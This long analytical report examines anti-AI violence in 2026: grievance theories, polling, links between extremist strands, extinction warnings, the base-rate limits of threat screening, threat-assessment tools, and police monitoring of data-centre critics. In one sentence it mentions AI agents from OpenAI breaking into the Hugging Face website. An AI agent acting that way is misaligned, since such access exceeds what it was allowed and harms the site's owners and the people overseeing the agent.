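In April 2026 Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, approached the question from the other end. Instead of asking what extremists believe, he asked what AI does to the society around them. His argument, which both HSToday and The Soufan Center summarise, has five steps:

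1. AI gives people grievances of three kinds. Some concern the economy, such as lost jobs and concentrated wealth. Some concern the state and other institutions, such as surveillance and weak regulation. Others concern private life, such as isolation or harm from a chatbot.
2. Victims often can't find a person to blame. If an automated system rejects a benefits claim, for instance, the engineers who designed it had never heard of the claimant, and the official who sent the letter did not make the decision. Veilleux-Lepage calls this the accountability gap.
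3. AI spreads faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems adapt, so people come to believe that lawful complaint is useless.
4. They turn their anger on people and buildings they can find.
5. A few of them become violent. As companies protect their executives, attackers move on to researchers, local officials and substations.

Veilleux-Lepage presents this as theory and has not tested it on a representative set of cases. He acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have such grievances and almost none of them attack anyone, but argues that the grievances are necessary for this kind of violence, not sufficient. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory as a whole hard to disprove, because any number of peaceful critics would be consistent with it, though its individual steps are easier to check.

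#### The grievances are real and widespread

Polls strongly support the first step. In March 2026 the American pollster Quinnipiac found that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned about AI and another 42 per cent somewhat concerned, according to HSToday. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent. *Trump Calls Opposition to AI Data Centers a Mistake* (2026), an opinion article in the Santa Barbara Independent, cites a Gallup finding that about seven in ten oppose building data centres. *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*, a news report from the Israeli site ynet, cites a CNN poll in September in which almost nine in ten said they were more concerned than excited about the growing number of data centres.

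These pollsters asked about different things. Someone can worry about AI without opposing it, or oppose a data centre without caring about AI. In the Gallup poll, half of the opponents cited excessive use of resources. Still, if 38 per cent of American adults are very concerned, that is about 100 million people. Over nine months, there were three known physical attacks in the United States, one of which has no reported motive. Peaceful opponents have also achieved much more than the attackers. HSToday reports that they blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

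#### People who feel ignored are readier to support violence

Those 75 projects are evidence that lawful opposition often works, but Veilleux-Lepage's third step depends on whether people believe that it does. Some research outside the field of AI supports him. *Fueling the fire* (2026), a study in *Political Psychology*, examined how anger combined with "external efficacy", the belief that politicians respond to people like oneself, among 1,713 American adults around the 2024 presidential election. According to Dolan's summary, *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* (2026), intense anger tended to increase support for undemocratic practices only among people who thought their voices did not matter.

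In February 2026, while Troy, Illinois, was considering a large data centre, a 33-year-old businessman wrote on Facebook that people should start shooting those involved, according to ynet, which draws on a CNN investigation. Police arrested him the same day. He described himself as a moderate Republican, said his words had been taken out of context and complained that the mayor and council were not really listening. He is charged with intimidation and harassment.

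But the survey measured what people said they would support, and very few people who express support for violence commit any. Each wave also sampled different people, so the survey cannot show whether a given person felt ignored before becoming angry. GNET cites a separate study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. Fear of technology might make people more accepting of violence, or a general distrust of society might produce both.

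#### Little evidence supports the accountability gap

The accountability gap is the most original part of the theory and has the least evidence. In the two American attacks with a reported anti-AI motive, the attacker easily found a person to blame. The Indianapolis councillor had publicly supported the data centre, and a city commission had approved the rezoning for it five days before the shooting, Exame reports. Altman runs the company that Moreno-Gama allegedly feared. Moreno-Gama was also worried about a future disaster, so there was no past injury that he could have struggled to blame on someone.

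A better example would be someone harmed by an automated system who could not find the person responsible and attacked a data centre instead. No known case fits that pattern.

The claim that attackers will move to softer targets has partial support. The Soufan Center says its monitoring already supports it, because some of the most threatening language concerns local decisions about data centres. But local officials may receive threats simply because they vote on the permits. To show that better protection elsewhere had redirected attackers to these officials, a researcher would need to find that threats against them rose after executives gained more security. The attack in Indianapolis came four days before the fire at Altman's home, so Altman's response to the fire can't have caused it.

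#### History shows that it can happen, not how often

Much of the rest is analogy. Veilleux-Lepage compares the present with the Luddites, the Earth Liberation Front and the people who burned mobile-phone masts in 2020 because they believed 5G signals spread Covid-19. The mast fires show that a grievance can lead to sabotage even when it rests on a false belief.

All of these examples involve technologies that people attacked. A fair estimate of the risk would also include technologies that disrupted people's work but met little or no violence, such as the automatic telephone exchange, which replaced many operators. Without them, we can't tell whether violence is a common or a rare response to disruption.

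Researchers at the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* project, who have surveyed Americans on the subject since 2022, report that support for political violence had decreased by mid-2026. Concern about AI had grown over roughly the same period. These trends count against the idea that anger about AI is making Americans in general more willing to accept violence. They don't refute Veilleux-Lepage, because a few attackers can act without public support.

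### Is there one movement?

People from these strands could all want to close the same data centre, but their broader goals are incompatible. An anarchist wants to abolish the state, while a neo-Nazi wants one that enforces a racial hierarchy. Someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction may want stronger governments that can stop companies from building dangerous systems.

There is no sign of an organisation behind them either. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a CSIS study, reviews the anti-AI violence so far and how new terrorist causes emerge. According to Exame, it counts the shooting in Indianapolis and the attack on Altman's home as terrorism, but found no links between the attackers and no group directing them. Lubrano also sees no coordinated campaign behind the wider series of attacks. He describes separate groups and individuals converging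 on similar targets.

Some threats have no ideology behind them. The man who told Anthropic that he would bring a pistol to its office wanted a refund, and he might have threatened another kind of company for the same reason. According to ynet, CNN found that American police had investigated about 70 alleged threats, acts of intimidation or planned assaults connected with data centres in a year, with almost no actual violence. Many seem to have arisen from local planning disputes, and nothing in ynet's report suggests that Kaczynski's ideas influenced the people involved.

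Those who defend a single category reply that the strands learn from each other, whatever they think of each other's goals. There is good evidence for this:

- Anders Breivik, the far-right extremist who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, copied passages from Kaczynski's manifesto into his own, and members of the American neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division reportedly tried to contact Kaczynski in prison.
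- A leader of Individualists Tending Towards the Wild said that the network had taken "some organizational experiences" from neo-Nazi groups. It also imitated Kaczynski's use of mail bombs.
- Italian police arrested a 26-year-old in Rome in April 2026 for allegedly preparing attacks inspired by Kaczynski. According to Lubrano, he ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and allegedly used it to spread guides to making weapons.

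An official memo in Colorado similarly warned in April that extreme anti-technology ideas appeal to anarchists, radical environmentalists and white supremacists, giving opposed movements a common cause.

Borrowing from others does not create an alliance, though. HSToday notes that Kaczynski rejected both Individualists Tending Towards the Wild and eco-fascism, yet both continued to draw on his example. Moreno-Gama's alleged remark about "Luigi'ing" executives alludes to a case that was not about technology, so a movement defined by shared inspiration would have to include people with no interest in AI.

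The evidence therefore indicates that these attackers share methods and heroes, but not a cause. A security team can reasonably study all the strands together to learn how such people attack, but it would be a mistake to assume that they want the same thing or that placating one strand will placate the others. For example, a developer could satisfy an environmentalist by using less water, but this would not matter to an accelerationist.

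### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

Moreno-Gama's alleged motive has led to an argument about the people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. If they are right, they have a duty to warn people, but a frightened listener might conclude that almost anything is justified to prevent that outcome.

#### The case for blaming the warnings

The case rests partly on the order of events. Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's online forum about two years before the attack, and The Soufan Center describes a progression from concern about AI safety to support for martyrdom. The document that police say he carried discussed extinction at length, so outsiders did not invent the connection between that fear and the alleged attack.

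It also rests on what the warnings contain. People who give them typically describe a catastrophe, name the companies bringing it closer and say that governments are failing to stop them. Veilleux-Lepage points out that a listener could accept all of this without distorting it, and would need to add only the belief that ordinary political means have failed and that he must act himself. To someone who believes that eight billion lives are at stake, killing a few people can seem justified.

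Warnings move people to act. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that superintelligent AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. A message that persuades hundreds of people to volunteer could plausibly push one unstable person to violence.

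#### The campaigners' answer

The Soufan Center reports that many organisations critical of AI, including the group Moreno-Gama had joined, distanced themselves from the attack and from violence as a form of protest. Even the more confrontational groups use tactics far milder than arson. Pull The Plug, a British group of about 300 members founded in January 2026, advocates direct action, which other AI campaigns have rejected. At a recent industry dinner in London, its activists unfurled a banner and shouted slogans until staff threw them out, Formosa Deportiva reports.

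Campaigners can also argue that the danger from AI does not justify violence. Killing a chief executive would not stop AI development, because the board would appoint another and rival companies would carry on. It would also discredit the campaign for regulation, which is the measure most likely to help. On this view, the attacker wrongly concluded for himself that the danger justified violence, and people who never proposed violence are not responsible for it.

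AI companies give these warnings as well as activists. Anthropic has told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". If activists stopped raising the idea, the public would still hear it from the companies.

Protest groups may prevent some violence by giving frightened people something lawful to do. One Pull The Plug member, a 28-year-old bartender, said that it was easy to "fall into a spiral that it's too late" and that she wanted to show people they were not powerless. Nobody has measured whether protest groups prevent violence. Moreno-Gama allegedly turned to violence despite having spent time in a peaceful group's forum, and there is no way to count the people such a forum may have calmed.

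Some experts partly blame the industry's optimists. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports their view that presenting AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. On this view, predicting that AI will take everyone's job and that resistance is pointless could be as dangerous as predicting extinction.

#### What would separate cause from pretext

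The warnings are a cause if the attacker would have harmed nobody without them, and a pretext if he was already heading towards violence and would have found another reason. Reading a manifesto can't settle which they were, because an attacker may sincerely believe in a reason he adopted late.

In an individual case, the most useful evidence is the order of events. If messages and medical records showed that Moreno-Gama had thoughts of killing or had fixed on some other enemy before he took an interest in AI, the warnings would look more like a pretext. They would look more like a cause if he had been peaceful until his fear of extinction grew. His lawyer says he was acutely psychotic, while the prosecution describes a man on a mission. Both could be true, since an illness might have made him violent and his fear of AI might have determined whom he attacked.

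Researchers could check across many cases whether attacks increase after prominent warnings. The late summer of 2026 offers a natural test, but a weak one. No known attack in August or September had this motive, but there was only one such attack in the nine months to July. At that rate, if attacks occur independently, the chance of two months without one is about 80 per cent. Even if the warnings had tripled the rate, the chance would still be about 50 per cent.

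An experiment could avoid the problem of small numbers. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to read a warning of extinction, an article that calls AI inevitable, or something unrelated, and then ask how far they would support violence against AI companies. A fourth group could read the same warning with an explicit rejection of violence added, to test whether such statements from campaigners make any difference. The experiment would measure attitudes rather than attacks, but it would let researchers directly compare the effects of the warnings and the industry's own predictions.

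## Can an attacker be recognised in advance?

Millions of people share the grievances and fears of the past year's attackers, and almost none of them will attack anything. A security team looking for the few who will can screen a large group for warning signs, or it can wait for a report about a particular person and investigate what they are doing. Screening fails because attackers are so rare that even a very accurate test would flag mostly harmless people. Investigating reported behaviour is more promising, although nobody has properly measured how often it identifies the right people.

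### Why screening fails

Suppose that 10,000 people post violent remarks about AI in a year and that five of them will go on to attack. A company has a test that flags 90 per cent of future attackers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. With these invented numbers, the test flags:

- Future attackers: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
- Harmless people: 0.05 × 9,995 = about 500

That makes about 504 people, of whom four or five, or under 1 per cent, are dangerous. The share is this low because of the base rate, which is how common something is in a group before anyone examines an individual. Only one poster in 2,000 is dangerous, so a small error rate among the other 1,999 produces far more false alarms than there are attackers.

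A flag is still useful to the company, because a flagged person has about a 1 in 112 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 2,000 before the flag. But someone has to look into all 504 people flagged. The Los Angeles police unit that handles stalkers and threats to city officials had five detectives carrying cases in 2024, according to the U.S. Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), a guide for American police forces. If those five split the 504 cases, each would have about 100.

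Even if a better test wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless people, about 96 per cent of the people it flagged would still be harmless. For half of those flagged to be dangerous, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,200 harmless people.

Applying the test to a different group helps much more. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 posters have also approached a target, for instance by turning up at the company's office or following an employee home, and four of the five future attackers are among those 40.

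| | All 10,000 posters | The 40 who also approached a target |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers in the group | 5 | 4 |
| Future attackers flagged | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Harmless people flagged | 500 | 1.8 |
| Share of those flagged who are dangerous | 0.9% | 67% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. It flags attackers 18 times as readily as harmless people (90 per cent against 5 per cent), so a flag multiplies the odds that a person is dangerous by 18:

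Odds after the flag = odds before the flag × 18

The odds rise from 1:1,999 to about 1:111 among all posters, and from 1:9 to 2:1 among those who approached a target.

Narrowing the group means the company misses any attacker who never approached anyone beforehand. The test would also probably make more mistakes in the smaller group, because harmless people who turn up at an office are often angry or fixated too, and so resemble attackers more closely. If it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of them, a quarter of those flagged would be dangerous, which is still far better than 1 per cent. An attacker's approach may also come too late to serve as a warning. Published accounts of the fire at Sam Altman's home mention no earlier visit there by the accused man.

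### How common the warning signs are

A useful warning sign is common among attackers and rare among everyone else. Researchers have studied attackers for decades but seldom asked how many ordinary people show the same signs. In *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) measured this by surveying 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. They compared the answers with records of 125 lone-actor terrorists who had planned attacks between 1990 and 2015.

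The researchers asked 706 of the respondents the most sensitive questions directly. Of these, 12.8 per cent had expressed a desire to hurt others, 10.9 per cent had dealt with extremists online, and 19.6 per cent had looked at an extremist group's propaganda. In a town of 100,000 people like these, a search for anyone who had expressed a desire to hurt others would find 12,800 people.

The terrorists were more likely than the public to have criminal convictions, military experience, a diagnosed mental disorder or a history of substance abuse, and to have recently lost a job or grown steadily angrier. But the public more often reported money troubles, difficult relationships, disrespect and feeling like a helpless victim, which people readily cite to explain an attack after it happens. Clemmow and colleagues concluded that no single factor predicts violent extremism.

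The comparison is uneven because the respondents described their own lives, while the researchers coded the terrorists' lives from court papers and news reports. A reporter may never learn that a friend broke a promise to a terrorist, so some troubles probably look rarer among the terrorists than they were. Respondents may also have withheld information. The researchers tried an indirect method that conceals each person's answers, but it gave impossible results, such as minus 40 per cent for online contact with extremists. The 12.8 per cent figure is therefore rough, but even if the true figure were a tenth of that, people who had expressed a desire to hurt others would still vastly outnumber attackers.

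### What known attackers did beforehand

The best-known research on attacks against prominent people comes from the US Secret Service, which protects the president. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) describes a study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent person in the United States between 1949 and 1996. Their targets included presidents, judges, celebrities and business executives. Sixty-seven of the 83 acted alone.

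Fewer than one in ten of the 83 had made a direct threat to the target or to the police. None of the 43 who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target first. Yet two-thirds of the 83 had said something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or written something in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

Researchers call it leakage when attackers disclose their violent intent to other people before acting. A diary that nobody else reads is not leakage in this sense, so the share of attackers whom an acquaintance could have reported may be lower than two-thirds. Gill, Horgan and Deckert later studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and also found that other people generally knew about the attacker's grievance, beliefs or intentions beforehand.

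These findings are why security professionals distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) note that many people who make threats do not pose one, and that some people pose a threat without ever making one. A company that searches only for explicit threats would have missed most of the people in the Secret Service study, and might have missed Daniel Moreno-Gama's forum messages.

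#### The missing comparison

The main weakness of this research is that it samples only known attackers. It can show how many attackers leak their intentions, but not how many people who leak them go on to attack, which is what a security team needs to know.

Suppose that 67 of 100 attackers told someone about their plans. If another 67 people said similar things but did not attack, a person who talks this way has an even chance of attacking. If 67,000 people talked this way without attacking, the chance is about one in 1,000. The Secret Service's figure is compatible with either case, because research that starts from a list of attackers leaves out people who talked about an attack but never carried one out.

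The sample could also understate the danger from people who make threats. Fein and Vossekuil point out that a quick response may have stopped many of them, and anyone the police stopped early enough would not be among the 83. They therefore advise investigators to look into every threat and also to pay attention to people who have made none.

#### No useful profile

The 83 people varied too much for a profile of the typical attacker to be useful. They were 16 to 73 years old, and almost half had attended college or graduate school. Few had been arrested for a violent crime. About two-thirds seemed socially isolated, but many people who never hurt anyone are isolated too.

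Political opinion would also have been a poor guide. Reason's *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin* quotes the study's finding that "more than a fourth" of its subjects had a history of interest in militant or radical organisations and beliefs, so a search for such a history would have missed most of them. Fein and Vossekuil identified eight main motives, most of them personal, including fame, revenge, a wish to die and a wish to save the world.

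Motives also change over time. Molly Amman of the FBI and a colleague updated the study with 58 attackers from 1995 to 2015. According to Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, almost none of them wanted fame. If an agency had used the earlier cases to build a profile of a fame-seeking assassin, the profile would have fit few of these later attackers.

Fein and Vossekuil also found that mental illness rarely played a key role, and that most mentally ill attackers could still plan. An investigator should therefore neither dismiss someone as too disturbed to be dangerous nor treat a diagnosis as a sign of danger.

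### How behavioural threat assessment works

Behavioural threat assessment uses a person's behaviour to judge whether they are moving towards violence. The Secret Service developed it to prevent assassinations, and schools, employers and police forces have adopted it. The Secret Service's guide describes roughly the procedure below. The example used here is the man from Oklahoma who told Anthropic that he would bring his pistol to its office to talk about a refund, though how Anthropic handled his case is not public.

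1. **A report arrives.** It may come from a relative, a colleague, a receptionist or another police force, and it should go to one central point. The behaviour doesn't have to be criminal. In the refund case, a customer-service employee would forward the message.
2. **Staff check for immediate danger.** If the man were already outside with a gun, the police would have to deal with that first, and the assessment would wait.
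3. **A short inquiry establishes the context.** The assessor may speak to the person who made the report, the man himself and someone who knows him well, and check criminal records and public posts. Many cases end here.
4. **A full assessment examines his grievance, planning and approach behaviour.** Does he blame a particular employee? Has he bought a weapon, asked about the building's entrances or booked a journey to San Francisco? Has he been there before? The assessor compares accounts from his family, workplace and other parts of his life, because people behave differently in different settings.
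5. **The team manages the case.** It tries to reduce whatever is pushing him towards violence and to make an attack harder. A human being might phone him about the refund, a relative might agree to store the pistol, and the office might give its guards his photograph. If he has broken the law, a criminal investigation can run alongside.
6. **The team reviews the case.** It checks whether the measures are working and stops when they are no longer necessary. CREST's *Extremist Risk Assessment*, from a British security research centre, notes that research on other kinds of crime favours frequent reassessment. Someone who was calm in March may lose his job in April.

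More than half of the 83 people in the Secret Service study had gone through a major upheaval, such as a bereavement or the loss of a job, in the year before they acted. An assessment can therefore become unreliable if it isn't updated when a person's circumstances change.

#### The contrast with profiling by opinion

Suppose a woman posts every day that AI will kill everyone and that governments must shut down the companies building it, but she has never shown an interest in where anyone works or lives. A man has no views on AI policy, but an AI company dismissed him, and he blames his former manager and has twice waited outside her house. Behavioural threat assessment would start with the man, and research on past attackers supports that choice, whereas an investigator who profiles by opinion would start with the woman.

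Opinions can still matter to an assessment. If the man began writing that killing his manager would be justified, that would be evidence about his intentions. The general belief that AI is dangerous would be very weak evidence, because so many people hold it.

The U.S. Secret Service recommends that police act at the first sign of concerning behaviour, without waiting for an explicit threat, and it presents the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, as an example. That office automatically sends certain police reports to analysts, including reports of a fixation on extremist material and of "statements regarding a desire to solve an unsolvable problem". Someone desperately worried about AI might meet the second criterion without intending violence. Such a low threshold will flag more future attackers, but also many more harmless people.

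According to the guide, the method "is not prediction", since its purpose is to help people and reduce risk. This answers part of the base-rate problem, because a company can tolerate many more false alarms if they lead to a friendly phone call than if they lead to an arrest. But the team still has to judge who is more dangerous in order to decide whom to investigate fully. A harmless person may also suffer if the police question his employer and family about him.

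### Does a checklist improve the judgement?

Assessors can use a checklist to avoid overlooking something important. The best-studied one for lone attackers is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, which the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy developed. It lists ten background characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a thwarted career, and eight warning behaviours that tend to appear closer to an attack. Assessors use the list to organise the evidence and then make their own judgement, rather than simply adding up the items.

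*The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a 2026 case study that Meloy co-wrote, reports that four of the warning behaviours have distinguished attackers from non-attackers in several studies:

- **Pathway:** researching, planning or preparing an attack.
- **Identification:** seeing oneself as a warrior or as the successor to an earlier attacker.
- **Energy burst:** a sudden increase in activity connected with the target.
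- **Last resort:** believing that violence is the only option left and that it has to happen soon.

The last of these closely resembles a belief that Veilleux-Lepage describes. In that account, a person who hears warnings of extinction would also have to adopt this belief before turning to violence.

#### Evidence from past cases

*Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* describes an early test on 22 people who carried out terrorist attacks in Europe between 1980 and 2015. Most of them showed 13 of the 18 items. The test had no comparison group, so it could not establish whether angry people who never attack show just as many.

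Later studies did include such people. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six tools, all published by the end of 2021. Four of the studies, covering 238 people, tested whether people with higher TRAP-18 scores were more likely to have committed extremist violence. The average correlation was 0.62, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Established tools for predicting ordinary reoffending reach about 0.3 to 0.5.

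The reviewers regard so high a figure as a reason for caution, and they give several grounds:

- The results varied widely, from 0.21 to 0.82. The highest came from a study of 44 people, only two of whom had been violent.
- In every study, the outcome was already known when the researchers scored the cases. A researcher who knows that a man killed someone may see warning signs in behaviour that would otherwise seem ordinary.
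- Most TRAP-18 studies relied on public sources such as news reports. When one team tried to score 77 cases this way, it could not fill in half of the items for the average person.
- Meloy co-wrote most of the studies and may receive royalties from the tool.

No study in the review assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent, which is the only real test of prediction. None measured how often TRAP-18 would wrongly flag harmless people in practice, or tested the judgements that assessors reach after using the list. Clesle et al. (2024) also reviewed tools of this kind and found that data on predictive accuracy were rarely available.

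In one of the four studies, a randomly chosen attacker had an 88 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-attacker. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 90 per cent of attackers would wrongly flag about 35 per cent of non-attackers. Among the 10,000 people who posted violent remarks, that would be about 3,500 false alarms, compared with 500 from the invented test. However, Meloy designed TRAP-18 to rank cases that investigators already have, not to screen the public.

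Assessors also need to agree with one another. Researchers who score the same cases usually do, but practitioners may not. When 33 trained practitioners applied a different tool, the British ERG22+, to two cases, their agreement was 0.47 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues consider anything below 0.60 unsatisfactory.

They conclude that nobody should base an important security decision on one of these tools alone, but that the tools are useful reminders of what to ask. This seems right, because an assessor who works through the list is less likely to forget to ask whether a man has given away his possessions or visited the building, even if nobody can say what his total score means.

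#### Why better evidence is hard to get

A proper test would follow everyone reported to security teams, score each person at the start, and record who attacks over the next few years. Attacks are so rare that the study would have to be enormous. Even among 10,000 people like those in the invented example, only five would attack in a year.

The researchers also could not ethically leave an apparently dangerous man alone to see what he does. If a team intervenes and he never attacks, the intervention may have worked or he may never have been dangerous. The Secret Service's guide acknowledges that successful prevention is difficult to measure. Researchers could make some progress by comparing places or companies that handle similar reports differently, though they would need many of them.

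### What can be foreseen

An assessor who knows about a particular person can often see that he has a grievance, is making preparations and is getting closer to a target. That is enough to justify acting, even though nobody can say whether his chance of attacking is 5 per cent or 50. The assessor may be wrong about the target, however. Many people in the Secret Service study considered more than one target, and Fein and Vossekuil found that they often finally chose one because an opportunity arose or another seemed out of reach. A man who is angry with one AI company might therefore attack another.

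Assessors can only judge people whom someone has reported, and some attackers will tell no one what they plan. The method depends on relatives, colleagues and strangers noticing something and knowing whom to tell, so how police and companies collect this information matters a great deal.

A forecaster can estimate how many attackers a population will produce without identifying any of them. If 10,000 people produce an average of five attackers a year, and they act independently, there will be between two and nine in about 93 per cent of years. The real rate of attacks on AI companies is much less certain than the rate in this example, but even a rough estimate can help a developer decide how much to spend on doors and guards, which also work against people whom nobody has reported.

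## How do police and companies assess the threat, and whom do they watch?

Threat assessors can judge only the people whom someone reports, so police and companies also search for threats themselves. They read social media, monitor protests and write general assessments of how dangerous the opposition to AI has become. In the United States, much of the police work goes through fusion centers, where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. The centers' assessments are usually confidential, but journalists obtained a large number in 2026, including one from Philadelphia that is public in enough detail to check.

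### The Philadelphia bulletin

The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, wrote a bulletin that covers data centres in December 2025. According to The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, the bulletin went to police agencies across the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* reports that the bulletin names no author and that about three of its 13 pages are on data centres. The Inquirer could not independently verify the document. A police spokesman declined to discuss it, but neither outlet reports a denial.

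The analysts' main conclusion was that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres in the region. American police use this term for people in the country who seek political or social goals through unlawful violence, without direction from a foreign terrorist group. The analysts had in mind people ranging from white supremacists to anarchists, and expected them to escalate, first by trying to disable data centres and later by breaking into the centres' computers for information or money.

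They had "medium confidence" that data centres in the region could face such threats. They also admitted that they had no specific information about plans to attack any in the Philadelphia area. For evidence they relied on news articles, a journal article and reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had compiled from public sources. The main items were:

- Internet users, supposedly local, who wrote of burning down data centres or visiting them with explosives.
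- A post on the Philly Anti-Capitalist blog calling for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI", a reference to the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The writer urged readers to smash their screens and to attack, but named no target.
- A Facebook meme about feeling "morally obligated" to sabotage data centres. People commenting on it discussed a proposed Amazon site near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a possible target.
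- A discussion on an online image board about using magnets, explosives or an electromagnetic pulse against data centres.

The bulletin also lists signs that the danger is growing in the short term. These include small acts of vandalism, but also activities that are not necessarily crimes: more disruptive protest, online calls to boycott or protest against local data centres, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills".

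### Does the evidence support the conclusion?

The evidence shows that some people were writing about attacks on data centres, but not that they were extremists, because nobody had identified them. A user who writes about explosives could be an experienced arsonist or a bored 14-year-old, and may not live near Philadelphia.

The forecast of escalation has much weaker support. To justify it, the analysts needed signs that hostility was growing or that someone was preparing to act. The Counter Extremism Project recommends looking for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action. The comments about Berwick at least named a target, and an investigator could reasonably have tried to find out who wrote them. But Berwick is nearly 100 miles from Philadelphia, and neither news account mentions reconnaissance or preparation.

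The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) later offered a way to judge posts like these. It draws on posts about data centres, mainly from X and Reddit, collected between July 2025 and July 2026. It found that people who were probably not serious tended to combine a violent word with a vague target, such as "a data center" or "everyone involved". The wish to burn down data centres fits that description. It also found that some users disguise threats with memes, emojis and misspellings to get past moderators, so the Philadelphia analysts were right not to dismiss a post just because it was a meme.

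Events since then have partly supported the general warning. Four months after the bulletin, someone shot at the Indianapolis councillor's home, and in June a man allegedly set off the explosion at the Mesa substation. But none of the known attacks took place near Philadelphia, and none of the American ones hit a data centre itself. The analysts could have strengthened their case in December by citing the arson at the Meudon building site the month before. It is unclear from either account whether they considered it.

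The list of warning signs is the weakest part because it includes things that happen whether or not an attack is coming. Suppose 100 regions have a proposed data centre, residents complain about electricity bills in 95 of them, and one of those 95 will be attacked. An officer who hears complaints in a region can raise the estimated chance of an attack there only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 95, which barely helps. If vandalism had occurred in only ten regions, including the one that will be attacked, an officer who saw it could raise the estimate to 1 in 10.

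These numbers are invented, but The Soufan Center found that electricity costs and strain on the grid were among the most common complaints about data centres. Police who treat such complaints as a sign of danger will therefore see danger almost everywhere a company wants to build a data centre.

### The documents Wired obtained

The Philadelphia bulletin was not an isolated case. In May 2026 *Wired* reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from DHS, the FBI and fusion centers. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, the documents cover everything from violent crime to local politics. They discuss the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group with extreme beliefs about AI and reported links to several killings. They also show that several fusion centers have followed town halls and budget meetings because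 residents complain there about data centres.

New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau used the label "anti-tech violent extremism", which Wired did not find in any public FBI or DHS report on domestic extremism. The bureau's analysts warned that disruption from AI over the next five years "may fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" and extremist violence, especially in large cities. This is a scenario rather than a finding, and while it may be worth planning for, officers can't use it to tell which protesters are dangerous.

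Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* quotes a fusion center in Western Pennsylvania, whose analysts warned that states, criminal groups, homegrown extremists and environmental extremists might target data centres. The analysts also worried that attackers might use data centres to mine cryptocurrency, or set up front companies to gain access to American data. These crimes are so different that a site manager could not tell from the list whether to spend money on a stronger fence or on checking customers' identities.

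The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center made the most serious claim in the published excerpts and did some of the most questionable monitoring. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) reports that the Center claimed anti-government extremists had carried out "pre-operational planning" against data centres. If the claim is true, the Center had the kind of evidence that Philadelphia lacked. Virginia has had at least one such plot, against an Amazon data centre in 2021.

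But staff at the same center also tracked lawful events that were not mainly protests against AI. *Anti-Tech Extremism Worries the Same Federal Government That's Been Fueling Anti-Tech Extremism* (Brown, 2026) cites a March report that included several "Tesla Takedown" protests and a "Break Up With Tech Rager" organised by Eject Elbit, a group that campaigns against investment in the Israeli arms maker Elbit.

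Northern Virginia's list of suspicious activities includes observing and photographing data centres, according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026). This is a better sign of a planned attack than criticism of electricity bills, since an attacker may well photograph a site first. But journalists, estate agents and residents preparing for a planning meeting also take such photographs. A photograph is stronger evidence if the same person also asks when the guards change shift, or comes back at night to look at the substation.

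#### SITE's monitoring

Private analysts such as SITE Intelligence Group, a company that tracks extremists online, also watch for hostility to technology. In January 2025, SITE issued bulletins about a "neo-Luddite" server on Discord, according to the video-game news site Attack of the Fanboy. In April 2025, it flagged a video from the progressive newsroom More Perfect Union, although the video contained no call for violence.

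SITE's director, Rita Katz, has defended this work. *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, reports that she pointed to a spike in threats of sabotage and argued that even trolling remarks can be valuable. She has a point, because some attackers do reveal their intentions casually. But her argument doesn't apply to the video, which contained no threat of any kind.

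### Firms that sell monitoring to companies

Companies can buy similar information. *Private Intelligence Firms Selling Dossiers on AI Data Center Critics* (Boguslaw, 2026) describes the products of three firms.

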